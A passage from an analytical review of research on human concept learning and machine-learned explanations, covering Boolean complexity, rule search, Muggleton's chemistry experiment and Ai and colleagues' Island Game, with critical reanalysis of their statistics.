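Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked in 1961 why some rules are harder to learn than others. They used eight objects, one for each combination of three two-valued features, and every rule picked out four of them. The 70 possible rules fall into six logical types if it doesn't matter which feature plays which part. The table describes each type using amoebas whose nuclei are small or large, light or dark, and round or angular. The lengths come from *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000), which used similar amoebas.

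| Type | Nuclei of the amoebas that belong | Length of formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | Small | 1 |
| II | Small and light, or large and dark | 4 |
| III | Small if round, light if angular | 6 |
| IV | At least two of small, light and round | 6 |
| V | Small, except that the small, dark, angular one is out and the large, dark, angular one is in | 6 |
| VI | None or exactly two of large, dark and angular | 10 |

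Shepard and colleagues found type I easiest, then type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally difficult, and type VI was hardest.

Feldman proposed that the difficulty of a category is proportional to its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it. Length here means the number of literals, where a literal is one mention of a feature or its opposite. Type II shows how this works. Let $a$ stand for large, $b$ for dark and $c$ for angular, with a bar for the opposite. Letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". Listing the four members one by one takes 12 literals, but the list can be shortened:

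$$\bar a\bar b\bar c + \bar a\bar b c + ab\bar c + abc = \bar a\bar b(\bar c + c) + ab(\bar c + c) = \bar a\bar b + ab$$

Every nucleus is either round or angular, so the expressions in brackets are always true and drop out, which leaves four literals. Type VI hardly shrinks, because changing any one feature of a member turns it into a non-member, so no feature ever drops out.

Feldman tested 41 types of category with three or four features. Participants saw all the objects on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into examples and non-examples. They then classified the same objects one at a time. Accuracy fell as the formula for the category got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". This may explain an old finding that "and" is easier to learn than "or", although both take two literals. "Large and dark" picks out one of the four combinations of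 size and shade, while "large or dark" picks out three. Length and labelling together explained about half the variation in scores.

This is good evidence that people find it easier to take in a category with a short description, but it is less direct evidence about search. Everything in the test had already been on the screen, so a participant with a perfect memory could have scored full marks without looking for a rule. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, also asked how far the result would extend beyond Boolean categories, which are defined by logical combinations of features. A rule such as *grandparent* is not Boolean, because it depends on finding a third person who links the other two.

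The match with the six types has not held up either. Finding the shortest formula is itself a hard search problem, and Feldman used approximate methods. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, applied a different procedure, obtained shorter formulas for some types, and found that length no longer predicted the order of difficulty. For example, the table's description of type III, "small if round, light if angular", translates directly into $\bar a\bar c + \bar b c$, which has four literals, while Feldman's formula has six. Type IV can be written as $\bar a(\bar b + \bar c) + \bar b\bar c$, which has five. By these lengths, type III should be as easy as type II, and type IV easier than type V.

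The order of difficulty also depends on the task. In later experiments, type II was easier than types III to V mainly when the instructions encouraged people to look for a rule or attend to particular features. It seems people don't always search for a compact rule, even when one exists. The broad trend in Feldman's data still holds after these corrections, but a count of literals is too crude to predict which of two similar rules a person will find harder.

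### Holding one candidate at a time

People might favour short rules without ever finding the shortest one. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, built a model of a learner who weighs a rule's simplicity against its mistakes:

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{rule}) \times e^{-bQ}$$

The first factor on the right is the rule's probability before the learner sees any examples, and it falls steeply as the rule gets longer. $Q$ is the number of examples the rule gets wrong, and $b$ sets how much each mistake counts.

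One case has nine examples with four features each. A one-literal rule gets seven of the nine right, while a four-literal rule gets all nine right but has a starting probability tens of thousands of times lower. With $b = 1$, one-literal rules are the most probable and the learner treats the two misfits as flukes, but with $b = 6$ the four-literal rule is the most probable. Repeating the same examples is equivalent to raising $b$, so with practice the model moves from simple, roughly correct rules to longer, more accurate ones.

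With $b = 3$, the model's predicted error rates for the six types are 0, 17, 24, 24, 25 and 48 percent, in the order that Shepard and colleagues found. The order holds even though the paper uses the four-literal formula for type III, partly because the model counts all the rules that fit fairly well, not only the shortest perfect one. Type VI is so hard because no simple rule fits it even approximately.

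Goodman and colleagues think it more plausible that each person ends up with "only one, or a few, hypotheses" than that each person weighs every rule, as an ideal learner would. Average scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because they would be the same if each person held a single rule and the share of people holding each rule matched its probability. Individual answers are more informative. Goodman and colleagues cite evidence that one person's answers to repeated questions vary much less than the group average would suggest, which is expected if that person is applying a fixed rule, right or wrong.

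Two accounts from 2017 describe how a person with so few candidates might move from one to the next. Neil Bramley and colleagues studied how people work out which parts of a system affect which others. In their account, a learner keeps a single picture of the connections and revises it a little at a time when new evidence conflicts with it. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people start from whatever a question brings to mind and generate only a few further hypotheses similar to it. This could explain why people's probability estimates shift with the examples the question mentions.

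These accounts differ from Goodman's model on what makes a rule hard to find. In Goodman's model, how likely people are to find a rule depends only on its starting probability and its fit to the examples. If people search locally, it also depends on where they start. Someone may miss a short rule because it is many small changes away from their first guess, especially if the rules along the way fit the examples worse than that guess.

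### Thirty candidates, or three thousand

*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger hypothesis space. The 389 participants in the main analysis tried to learn rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone found it within three examples. Another outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, so [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. About half the participants never found that rule.

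There were 100 such rules. For each rule, people typed answers to up to 11 problems and saw the correct list after each answer. On average they were right 52 percent of the time, while a random answer would be right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. The averages for individual rules ranged from 4 to 87 percent. Programming experience made little difference. People with none were right 49 percent of the time, and those with substantial experience were right 53 percent of the time.

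The median answer took 14.7 seconds, and a quarter of answers took more than 29.5. In half a minute, a person can consider only 30 to 60 candidates if each takes half a second to a second, or 3,000 to 6,000 if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds. Nobody has measured how long people take to consider a candidate in this task, so the true number could be anywhere from 30 to 6,000. Even 6,000 is far fewer than a program needs if it tries the possible rules in order of length. Two such programs performed no better than the bottom quarter of participants, even with tens of millions of steps for the harder rules.

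Rule and colleagues suggest that people need so little search because they reason backwards from the examples. Their program, MPL, can memorise the examples, line them up, keep whatever they have in common and put a variable wherever they differ. This short chain of reasoning is enough to find the rule with the stray 4, even though the rule itself is long. With 5,000 steps, MPL found better rules on average than a similar program without these techniques found with five million. Even with 20 steps per problem, it learned at a rate within the range of human performance.

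On this account, a rule's difficulty depends on both its length and the length of the reasoning that leads to it. Versions of MPL that used only one of these did much worse. However, Rule and colleagues gave MPL techniques that suit lists and chose mostly problems where those techniques would help. For problems that need recursion, MPL found a recursive solution in only 34 percent of runs. People were right well over half the time on some of the problems MPL failed to solve, such as reversing a list or finding its largest number. People evidently have shortcuts that MPL lacks, and which shortcuts work depends on the problem.

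Metagol, an ILP system, was one of the two programs that did so badly. It was also the teacher in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment to test Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

### The chemistry experiment

Muggleton and colleagues wanted a rule that participants would not already know, so they disguised the *grandparent* rule as a chemistry problem. The participants read that they worked in a laboratory and had observed two reactions, *q1* and *q2*. They saw a list of 21 observations, each showing one reaction turning one substance into another. For example, *q2(aa,ac)* meant that *q2* turned *aa* into *ac*. The list was a family tree with *q1* in place of *father*, *q2* in place of *mother* and two-letter codes in place of names.

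The participants also saw ten test results. Five pairs of substances were "exothermic", meaning that a chain of reactions from one to the other released energy, and five were not. From these results, Metagol produced the four *grandparent* clauses under their new names. By these clauses, X and Y are exothermic if two reactions in a row, of any kind, lead from X to Y. For example, *q2* turns *aa* into *ac* and then *ac* into *ag*, so *aa* and *ag* are exothermic. The five negative pairs ruled out some obvious alternatives. Two needed only one reaction, one needed three, one was in reverse order, and one had no chain from the first substance to the second.

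The 43 participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the usual language for writing logic programs. Muggleton and colleagues randomly assigned 22 of them to look for the rule first. They studied the observations and test results, described the rule in Prolog or in ordinary language, and answered seven questions about further pairs. Then they saw Metagol's clauses and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task, saw the clauses and took the test once. The session lasted about 20 minutes.

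Only one of the 22 found the rule. Nine wrote no rule, so the success rate among those who did was one in 13. The article prints three of the wrong answers, two of them in Prolog, which makes them easy to check against the ten results. One student wrote a single clause, *q2* followed by *q1*, which is one of the four correct clauses. It gets seven of the ten results right and misses three of the positive pairs. Another student's rule counted a pair as exothermic unless *q1* links the two substances directly, or *q2* on the first and *q1* on the second give the same product. It gets eight right. Both rules are short and mostly correct, as Goodman's model predicts for a learner who has not yet seen enough to give up on simple rules, but two answers are too few to test the model.

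Muggleton and colleagues left the successful student, who had full marks on both tests, out of the comparison of scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's clauses and 5.24 afterwards. The group that saw the clauses from the start averaged 4.33. The fairest comparison is between 4.33 and 1.76, since both are averages from a group's first test. The difference is 2.57 questions, an explanatory effect of +0.37. Including the successful student reduces the effect to about +0.33.

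Five questions were true or false and two had four possible answers, so guessing on all of them would have earned about 3 points. The students' first score averaged well below that, presumably because they could also answer "don't know", which scored nothing. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect greater willingness to answer. Compared with guessing, the group that saw the clauses at once gained 1.33 questions, or +0.19, which is about half the improvement the published scores suggest.

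People who had looked for the rule themselves scored 0.91 points higher after the explanation than people who saw the explanation right away. The difference was not significant (p = 0.119), and with groups this small, the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a gain of about two questions. If the difference is real, people may have benefited from struggling to find the rule, or just from having taken a similar test before.

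The experiment remains a standard reference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), for example, describes it as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The experiment shows that a rule can be hard to find but fairly easy to apply. Explanations would be of little use if everyone who could apply a rule could also find it on their own.

The study tested only one such rule, so it can't show how common they are. Its participants could also read Prolog. The results with lists suggest this may not have helped them much in the search, but it must have helped them use the four clauses. People without this training might have found the clauses as baffling as the observations. Even these students got at least a quarter of the questions wrong after reading the complete rule. Because they received the whole rule, the experiment can't show how much of it they needed.

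### Why a small hypothesis space helps

The size of the hypothesis space gives a clue to how much they needed. Metagol considers only clauses that fit templates its user supplies. If the only template is a chain of two reactions, there are four possible clauses and 15 possible programs, as with *grandparent*. Only one of these programs fits the ten test results, because the positive pairs include all four combinations of *q1* and *q2*, and each pair fits only one combination. A student who knew the template could have found the rule with five lookups, one for the middle substance in each positive pair.

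The students did not have the template, and the second wrong answer shows that some of them considered reactions that run from both substances to a common product. Allowing each reaction to run in either direction raises the number of clauses from 4 to 16 and the number of programs from 15 to 65,535. At one program a second, searching the smaller space would take 15 seconds and searching the larger one would take more than 18 hours. The larger space still does not include direct links, chains of three, or exceptions, all of which a student might reasonably have considered.

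People use shortcuts instead of searching like that. One is to line up the examples, which is harder here than with lists because each list problem shows everything the rule depends on. A pair such as *aa* and *ag* doesn't show the substance in between, and a student who isn't looking for one has no reason to go back to the 21 observations to find it. This is probably why people outperformed Metagol on lists but needed its help with chemistry.

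The general argument for small hypothesis spaces is that an explanation helps by removing candidate rules that the reader would otherwise have to search. It helps little if the reader would soon have found the rule anyway, as with the rule that doubles every number in a list. It helps most when the right rule is one of thousands, or is far from anything the reader would try first, provided the reader can follow the explanation. A concept learned earlier can also spare the reader some of this search, as *parent* does for someone learning *grandparent*.

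If the argument is right, an explanation also may not have to state the whole rule. Metagol's four clauses left only one candidate, but the students had to remember and apply all four. A hint that the answer involves two reactions in a row would have been much easier to remember, and would have left 15 candidates, few enough to search by hand. Muggleton and colleagues could have tested this with a third group that received only the hint. If that group had scored about as well as the others, most of the benefit would have come from narrowing the search, whereas a much lower score would have meant that the students needed the clauses themselves.

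## When does an explanation leave people worse off than none?

The students in the chemistry experiment did better after seeing the machine's rule, but Ai and colleagues later found a case in which people who had seen a machine's explanations did worse than people who had only studied the examples. Their trial, the Island Game, tested their theory of when explanations help, the cognitive window. The theory limits how many candidate rules a learner would have to consider and how much work a rule may take to apply. Michie's human window also dealt with memory and calculation, but the cognitive window gives a formula for each limit.

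### The search condition

ILP systems like Metagol build each clause from a template whose predicates are blank. One of the four templates in the trial looks like this:

```
__(A,B) :- __(A,B), __(B).
```

If the learner fills the blanks with *win in two*, *move* and some property of board B, the clause means that a player can win in two moves by going from board A to board B, provided that B has the property.

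The size of the hypothesis space follows from counting the ways to fill the blanks. Let there be $m$ templates and $p$ predicates, and let no template have more than $j$ conditions after the "if". Writing a clause means choosing one of the $m$ templates, then one of the $p$ predicates for the part before the "if" and one for each condition. That makes at most $m \times p^{1+j}$ clauses. A program with $n$ clauses repeats this choice $n$ times, so the number of programs is at most

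$$(m\,p^{1+j})^n = m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

For the Island Game, Ai and colleagues count four templates with at most two conditions each and two predicates, one for making a move and one for counting a player's pairs. Each clause then has 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities, and the total grows quickly with the number of clauses:

| Clauses | Candidate programs | Time to try them all at one a second |
|---|---|---|
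| 1 | 32 | half a minute |
| 2 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 7 | 34,359,738,368 | about 1,090 years |

These figures are better for comparing rules than as exact counts. The formula overcounts because it counts the same clauses in a different order as a different program and includes clauses that nobody would consider. For *grandparent*, with one template and the predicates *father*, *mother* and *grandparent*, it gives 27 possible clauses instead of four, because it also allows definitions of *father* and *mother*. It undercounts in other ways. With only two predicates, there is no name for the concept the learner is trying to define, such as winning in two moves. The formula also omits the choices of whose pairs and how many, which a condition about pairs must specify.

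The search condition is a conjecture that an explanation does harm if the rule's hypothesis space is larger than a group's "cognitive bound", which differs between groups of people. Ai and colleagues suppose that each group has a largest number of clauses that all its members can comprehend, and they calculate the bound by putting that number into the formula as $n$.

As long as the templates and predicates stay the same, a limit on the number of candidate programs is equivalent to a limit on the number of clauses, like the old rule of seven plus or minus two. The formula adds a new prediction only when the vocabulary changes. With four predicates instead of two, each clause has 256 possibilities, so two clauses give 65,536 programs and three give almost 17 million. A group that can deal with about a million candidates should therefore manage four clauses when it knows two predicates, but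 only two clauses when it knows four. That would be surprising and worth testing, but the trial used a single vocabulary. The conjecture also doesn't specify whether a group's limit on clauses or its limit on candidates would stay fixed when the vocabulary changes.

The formula is based on a view of people as version space learners. A version space is the set of all rules that fit every example so far, and the learner narrows it as more examples arrive. This resembles simultaneous scanning in Bruner's card experiments, but people may keep only one or a few candidates in mind, as Goodman and colleagues suggest. A limit of a million candidates can't literally describe what anybody did in a trial of at most an hour, but it may still be a reasonable measure of how much there was to search.

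### The cost condition

The other condition needs a measure of the effort it takes to apply a rule. Ai and colleagues define the cognitive cost of a program as the number of symbols a person would have to process while running it on a particular question. A variable costs 1, and a constant costs as many units as it has characters. A predicate costs 1 plus the cost of everything in its brackets. The final "true" or "false" costs 1. The cost of running program $P$ on question $q$ is the sum over every expression $t$ that comes up along the way:

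$$Cog(P,q) = \sum_{t} C(t)$$

Their example is a single move in noughts and crosses, with X to play on this board:

```
x x o
. x .
o . o
```

The program represents the board as the letter *b* followed by the contents of nine squares, with *e* for an empty one, so each board takes 10 symbols. The task is to find a board, S, that the player can reach from the current one. Putting an X at the bottom of the middle column produces one such board and also wins the game.

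| Step | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question: *move*(this board, S) | 1 + 10 + 1 | 12 |
| Find an answer: *move*(this board, new board) | 1 + 10 + 10 | 21 |
| Finish with "true" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

They describe this as a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. But their measure grows with every step a program takes, so it is closer to running time.

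The cost is a sum, not a measure of how much a person has to remember at any one moment. A procedure with many small steps, each of which the player can forget immediately, may have as high a cost as one in which the player has to remember everything at once. The starting board also counts twice in the example, although a player can look at it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up paper on teaching people to sort, caps the number of expressions that count towards the total. The cap is meant to represent limited working memory and guarantees that the calculation ends, but the cost is still a sum.

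The cost condition compares a rule with a benchmark, which is a program that solves the same problem with as few of the available predicates as possible. In noughts and crosses, two predicates are enough, one for making a legal move and one for recognising a win. MIGO, an earlier ILP system, learned to play using these two. Its rule for winning in two moves is to make a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and every reply leaves the player an immediate win. Checking this by brute force on a board with five empty squares could mean going through up to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences of moves. For a win in three moves from a board with seven empty squares, there could be up to 2,520.

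The teacher in the trial was MIPlain, a version of MIGO that also knew how to count pairs (two marks in a line that is still open). It learned these rules:

- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves the opponent none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once the opponent has blocked it and you have no pair left, you must be able to win in two moves by the previous rule.

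The rules for one, two and three moves have one, two and seven clauses, because the three-move rule contains the two-move rule. MIPlain's rules have a lower cognitive cost than MIGO's for two and three moves. For one move, the two systems learned the same rule, so the cognitive cost is equal.

This comparison treats counting pairs as a single step, because Ai and colleagues neglect the work inside a basic predicate "for simplicity". On a real board, the player has to check eight lines for each move they consider, or 40 lines when there are five empty squares. Somebody who sees pairs at a glance avoids most of that work, but a beginner doesn't. The saving from MIPlain's rules therefore depends on how well the reader already knows the concept, which the formula doesn't account for.

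### Why would too much explanation do harm?

In symbols, with $E_{ex}$ for the explanatory effect, $S$ for the rule's hypothesis space and $B$ for the group's bound, the two conjectures are:

$$E_{ex} < 0 \quad \text{if} \quad |S| > B$$

$$E_{ex} \le 0 \quad \text{if} \quad Cog(\text{rule}) \ge Cog(\text{benchmark})$$

In *Explanatory Effects of Machine Learned Logic Theories*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues conjecture that an explanation is harmful if the learner would have to search too large a space. They also conjecture that an explanation brings no benefit unless it provides a mental shortcut, so that applying the rule takes less mental effort than solving the problem from minimal knowledge. These conjectures don't guarantee that a rule will help if it avoids both problems.

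The condition that an explained method must save effort is close to common sense, since nobody gains from a method as laborious as the one they would have used anyway. The prediction of harm is bolder, because self-learners face the same problems and have at least as many candidate rules to search. If there are too many rules for anybody to search, we would expect both groups to fail and the explanatory effect to be zero. For the explained group to do worse, the explanation must also take something away, such as time, attention or a rough method that was working.

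In the follow-up paper, Ai and colleagues suggest that people learn only a fraction of a long rule. Their plans are then incomplete, which makes mistakes more likely. A position from ordinary noughts and crosses shows how this could happen. X is to play and can win in three moves:

```
X O .
. . .
. . .
```

Taking the bottom left corner gives X a pair in the left column. The opponent has to block it, and X then takes the centre, which gives X two pairs while the opponent has none. Taking the bottom right corner also gives X a pair, along the diagonal, but the opponent blocks it by taking the centre, which gives them a pair in the middle column. If X then takes the bottom left corner, X has two pairs as planned but loses, because the opponent completes the column. A player who remembers "make one pair, then two" but forgets the condition about the opponent's pairs can make this mistake.

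Half a rule can still be good advice, though. Four moves on this board give X a pair, and three of them lead to a forced win, so a player who remembered only "make a pair" and chose among the four at random would be right three times out of four. Whether a fragment does harm depends on which fragment the player remembers and how well they would have played without it. Ai and colleagues don't break down the mistakes made in three-move positions by players who were given explanations, so we can't tell from their data whether fragments like these were responsible.

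### The Island Game

The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which the three islands stand for three of the eight winning lines and the resources stand for the other five. Earlier research on such disguises had found that people can transfer a solution once they recognise the original problem, but that surface similarity strongly affects whether they recognise it. Ai and colleagues chose a disguise because their three earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect, which they attributed to both the complexity of the explanations and people's experience.

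Each participant played the side that moves first. The tests before and after training had 15 positions each, five for each length of win. In the nine training positions, the explained group saw which of two moves was right and what would follow from each, with pictures of the boards and short comments. According to the comments in one three-move example, the right move gave the player a pair on one island, the opponent then blocked it, and the player's next move made two pairs, in water and fish, while the opponent had none. The comment beside the boards that followed from the wrong move was "Not enough pair(s)".

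The researchers tied the explanations to particular boards because several studies had found that people often can't use a verbal explanation without a concrete problem in front of them. The researchers also adjusted the wording by hand when they translated MIPlain's rules into English. The trial therefore tested one presentation of the rules, and a clumsy comment could have lowered scores even if the rule behind it was fine.

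The main comparison was between 29 explained players and 29 self-learners, all recruited online and all with middling scores on the first test:

| Position | Clauses in rule | Candidate programs | Cheaper than the benchmark? | Result of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | 32 | No, equal | No observable effect |
| Win in two moves | 2 | 1,024 | Yes | Beneficial (p = 0.028) |
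| Win in three moves | 7 | about 34 billion | Yes | Harmful (p = 0.005) |

The theory predicts this pattern if the group's limit is between two and seven clauses. The one-move rule takes too much work to apply, and it brought no benefit. The two-move rule is short enough and takes little enough work to apply, and it helped. The three-move rule also takes little enough work, but it is too long, and it did harm.

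In three-move positions, the two groups started at the same level, and the group given explanations did worse after seeing them. Ai and colleagues report the p-value of 0.005 for that decline, but their abstract says this group did significantly worse than people who learned unaided. Under their definition, only a comparison with those self-learners can establish harm. The two descriptions agree unless the self-learners also got worse, but a decline within one group is weaker evidence than a difference between the two groups.

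The evidence for harm is nevertheless stronger than the evidence for benefit. Multiplying each p-value by three, a common correction for testing three kinds of position, gives 0.015 for the harm and 0.084 for the benefit, so only the harm falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. Each person answered only five questions of each kind per test, so one lucky guess changed a score by 20 percentage points.

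The data from the Bamberg students neither confirm nor contradict these results. Only two players who learned on their own were compared with seven who received explanations. Scores in the explanation group varied so much that Ai and colleagues found no significant loss of performance.

A smaller set of answers hints at how robust the harm is. Thirty of the online participants were asked to describe the strategy behind six of their moves. In three-move positions, self-learners had chosen correctly on 15 of the 29 moves they described, and players given explanations on 14 of 29. Among the students, self-learners were correct on 6 of 9 and those given explanations on 14 of 19. The set favored wrong or hesitant moves, which probably makes the groups look more alike than they were. Still, these numbers show no sign of a large loss.

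### Where the limits of two and four clauses come from

Applying the search condition requires knowing a group's limit, which Ai and colleagues estimated from the participants' written descriptions. MIPlain's three-move rule contains four conditions about pairs, and the researchers counted how many of them each description covered. Few of the online participants' descriptions covered more than one, and few of the students' covered more than two. When the seven clauses are read in order, the first two contain one condition about pairs and the first four contain two. The researchers concluded that the online participants could search programs of up to two clauses and the students programs of up to four.

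The conversion seems to assume that people learn a rule starting with its first clause. But a participant who described only the final step, making two pairs at once, would also have covered just one or two conditions, and those come from the last clause. People can also play better than they can explain, so they may be able to learn much more than they can write down.

The limits were inferred from people's descriptions of their strategies, which came from the same trial whose results the limits are supposed to explain. If people do badly in three-move positions because those positions are hard, they will probably also describe their three-move strategies badly. A low limit inferred from those descriptions will then appear to predict the poor performance. An independent test would measure the limit on one task and use it to predict how explanations will affect performance on another.

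The exact values also made no difference to the outcome, because MIPlain had no rule with three to six clauses. Any limit from two to six clauses would have given the same three predictions. That range corresponds to a bound of anywhere from about a thousand to just under 34 billion candidate programs. The trial is consistent with a limit somewhere in this range, but it provides no evidence that students have a higher limit than other people, because the student groups were too small to show an effect either way.

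### Long rules and hard positions

The seven-clause rule was also the rule for the hardest positions. In the examples in Ai and colleagues' slides, three of the board's nine squares are empty when a player can win in one move, five when the win takes two moves, and seven when it takes three. Players in three-move positions therefore had more moves to choose from and had to look further ahead, whether or not they had seen an explanation.

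Difficulty may change how an explanation affects people, though it can't by itself explain a gap between two groups that answered the same kinds of question. When a position is hard, people given an explanation may stop trying to work it out and copy a surface feature of the training boards. Self-learners may instead rely on habits such as taking the centre, which often work early in the game. The trial can't separate these possibilities from the effect of the rule's length, because length and difficulty rose together. A fairer test would pair a long rule with easy problems and a short rule with hard ones.

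Other accounts would predict the same three results. Explanations may help with moderately difficult problems, be redundant for easy ones and confuse people on very hard ones. Or the three-move explanations may have contained too much to read. A later survey, *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining*, cites the trial as evidence that too many explanations can cause "cognitive overload", which concerns the amount of information rather than the number of candidate rules. Ai and colleagues had explained the schoolchildren's results in the same way.

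If overload causes the harm, designers should be able to reduce it by giving people more time, shortening sessions, or leaving out the commentary on wrong moves. If the size of the search causes it, extra time would help only a little, because even a person with several hours can't get through billions of candidates. Telling people what form the rule takes would help more. Ai and colleagues recorded how long people took on each test question, but they showed everyone the same nine training positions and did not vary the amount of explanation independently of the rule.

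The theory also varies slightly between summaries. In the formal version, too large a hypothesis space is enough to cause harm. In the introduction to the same article, Ai and colleagues attribute harm to a large search space combined with a lack of shortcuts, but by their own calculation the three-move rule did have a shortcut. In a 2025 paper about explanations written by language models, Muggleton and colleagues summarise the earlier work as showing that explanations become counterproductive when their content "exceeds the cognitive cost of solving the problem unaided". This merges the two conditions into one and changes the original prediction from no benefit to harm. The Island Game included no rule that was both long and costly, so it can't help to choose between these versions.

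### What a null result can show

The evidence for the cost condition is that Ai and colleagues found no significant benefit from a mentally demanding rule in one-move positions. They had set up the test so that the hypothesis to reject was that such a rule helps, and they rejected it on the basis of this result. But the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. With 29 people in each group, a true difference would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so smaller benefits would often be missed.

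In the follow-up paper, Ai and colleagues adopt a stricter rule, under which a difference that isn't significant counts as neither beneficial nor harmful. By that standard, the one-move result is not evidence for the cost condition. They test the condition again in the sorting trial, and again predict no benefit. A test that predicts no benefit tends to support the theory whenever the sample is small or the measurement is noisy. Researchers could guard against this by fixing the smallest effect that matters in advance, as Baer and colleagues did.

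The null result probably wasn't a ceiling effect, since players did miss immediate wins. Among the one-move choices that online participants described, self-learners were right on 16 of 28 and players given explanations on 12 of 24, although mistakes are again overrepresented in this set. One participant could have won at once by taking the last territory on an island, but instead blocked the opponent on another island. MIPlain's rule for such positions is to make the winning move, and the participant already knew that this was the aim of the game. They needed help spotting the winning territory. This fits the reasoning behind the cost condition, that a rule with no shortcut can't reduce slips in applying it.

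A simpler account would fit just as well, namely that an explanation is useless if it tells people what they already know. The two accounts differ for a rule that is new to the reader but takes a lot of work to apply, such as a long calculation that always finds the right answer. According to the cost condition, such a rule can't help. That seems doubtful when the reader has no method of their own, because the condition compares the rule with the least demanding program in terms of predicates, not with what the reader would actually do. Someone who knows the rules of noughts and crosses may not know how to search all 60 sequences.

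The explanations also did little to help people describe the two-move strategy, even where they helped people play it. Among the online participants, 2 of 37 descriptions from the explained group were high quality, against 1 of 33 from self-learners. Among the students, the figures were 9 of 23 and 1 of 9, which account for nearly all of the overall difference. Ai and colleagues take this as confirmation that explanations improve descriptions in two-move positions, but in the online group the explained participants gave only one more high-quality description than the self-learners.

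Although their tables list both conditions as "confirmed", the researchers call the results preliminary in their conclusions, describe the domain as rather narrow, and acknowledge that the groups varied greatly in size. They also limited the theory to examples without errors and to a simple class of logic programs. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, Ai likewise calls the theoretical part "preliminary". It is fair to conclude from the trial that machine explanations can do harm and that they did so where the rule was longest, but the reason is still open.

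### If people get the whole rule

The players in the Island Game saw explanations of particular boards. To use them on new boards, they had to work out what the explained moves had in common. This is easier than starting from examples alone, but it is still a search for a rule, so it makes sense that the size of the hypothesis space would matter. A person who is given the general rule in writing doesn't have to search. The conjecture doesn't separate these two cases, because the definition of explanatory effect covers any explanation based on the machine's rule.

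The first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, which gave students complete programs for four family relations, suggests that the distinction is important. Every student saw two of the programs with the invented predicate *parent* and two without it. Combining the published scores for students who named the relation correctly, incorrectly or not at all gives these averages:

| Relation | Clauses without *parent* | Clauses with *parent* | Average score out of 7 |
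|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |

Students scored highest on *great-grandparent*, although about half of them saw an eight-clause version. Even if everyone who saw the short version got full marks, the others would have averaged about 5.5 out of 7. By the formula, the eight-clause version is one of nearly two quadrillion possible programs, over 50,000 times as many as for the three-move rule in the Island Game. If the search condition applied to rules that people read in full, and if these students had the same four-clause limit as those at Bamberg, the eight-clause version should have left them worse off than self-learning. That is hard to believe because, although the experiment had no self-learning group, students in the chemistry experiment averaged only 1.76 out of 7 before they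 saw the four-clause *grandparent* rule.

The eight clauses of *great-grandparent* list every combination of *father* and *mother* over three generations, so a reader who notices the pattern can replace them with a single idea. *Ancestor* has half as many clauses but is recursive, and students scored two points lower on it. Everyone saw the programs in the same order, so practice may have raised the scores for *great-grandparent*, which came third. Practice can't explain the low scores on *ancestor*, which came last, though fatigue might have contributed.

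These students had also taken a Prolog course and could still see the program when the questions began, whereas the Island Game players had no text to consult during the final test. If the players had been given the three-move rule in general form and then could no longer see it, they would not have had to search, but they would still have had to remember four conditions about pairs, in the right order, while imagining three moves ahead.

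## How do length and format affect people who have the explanation in front of them?

People often keep an explanation beside them while they use it, as they would a checklist. They don't have to remember the rule, but following it still takes working memory.

Even with the *grandparent* rule on the desk, a reader who wants to know whether John is Harry's grandparent has to remember Mary's name while checking whether she is Harry's parent. Her name is an intermediate result, which appears in neither the question nor the rule. Each lookup also interrupts the reader, who has to remember what to look for and where to resume. With pencil and paper, the reader could write much of this down instead of remembering it, as people do in long multiplication.

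Notes help less if a person has to consider several things at once. In 1998, the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues proposed measuring this load by relational complexity, the number of variables a person must relate in a single step. "Ann is older than Ben" relates two variables. Adding two numbers relates three, the two numbers and their sum, and a proportion such as "2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6" relates four.

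In Halford's theory, people can reduce the load by splitting a task into smaller steps or by chunking. A driver can chunk distance and time, for example, by treating speed as one quantity instead of a relation between the two. But the driver has to unpack the chunk to work out what happens to the speed if the journey takes twice as long.

Some relations can't be split into parts and understood one at a time. For example, a drug might help young patients more than old ones, but only at a high dose and only in women. In 2005, Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. Even with the graphs in view, people were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and they did no better than chance with five.

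Most machine-learned rules are easier than this in one respect, because people can work through them one step at a time. A decision tree, for example, compares one property with one threshold at each question. The experiments below mostly varied the number of steps and how hard it was to find the next one, so they don't test Halford's limit.

### Lines, terms and new concepts

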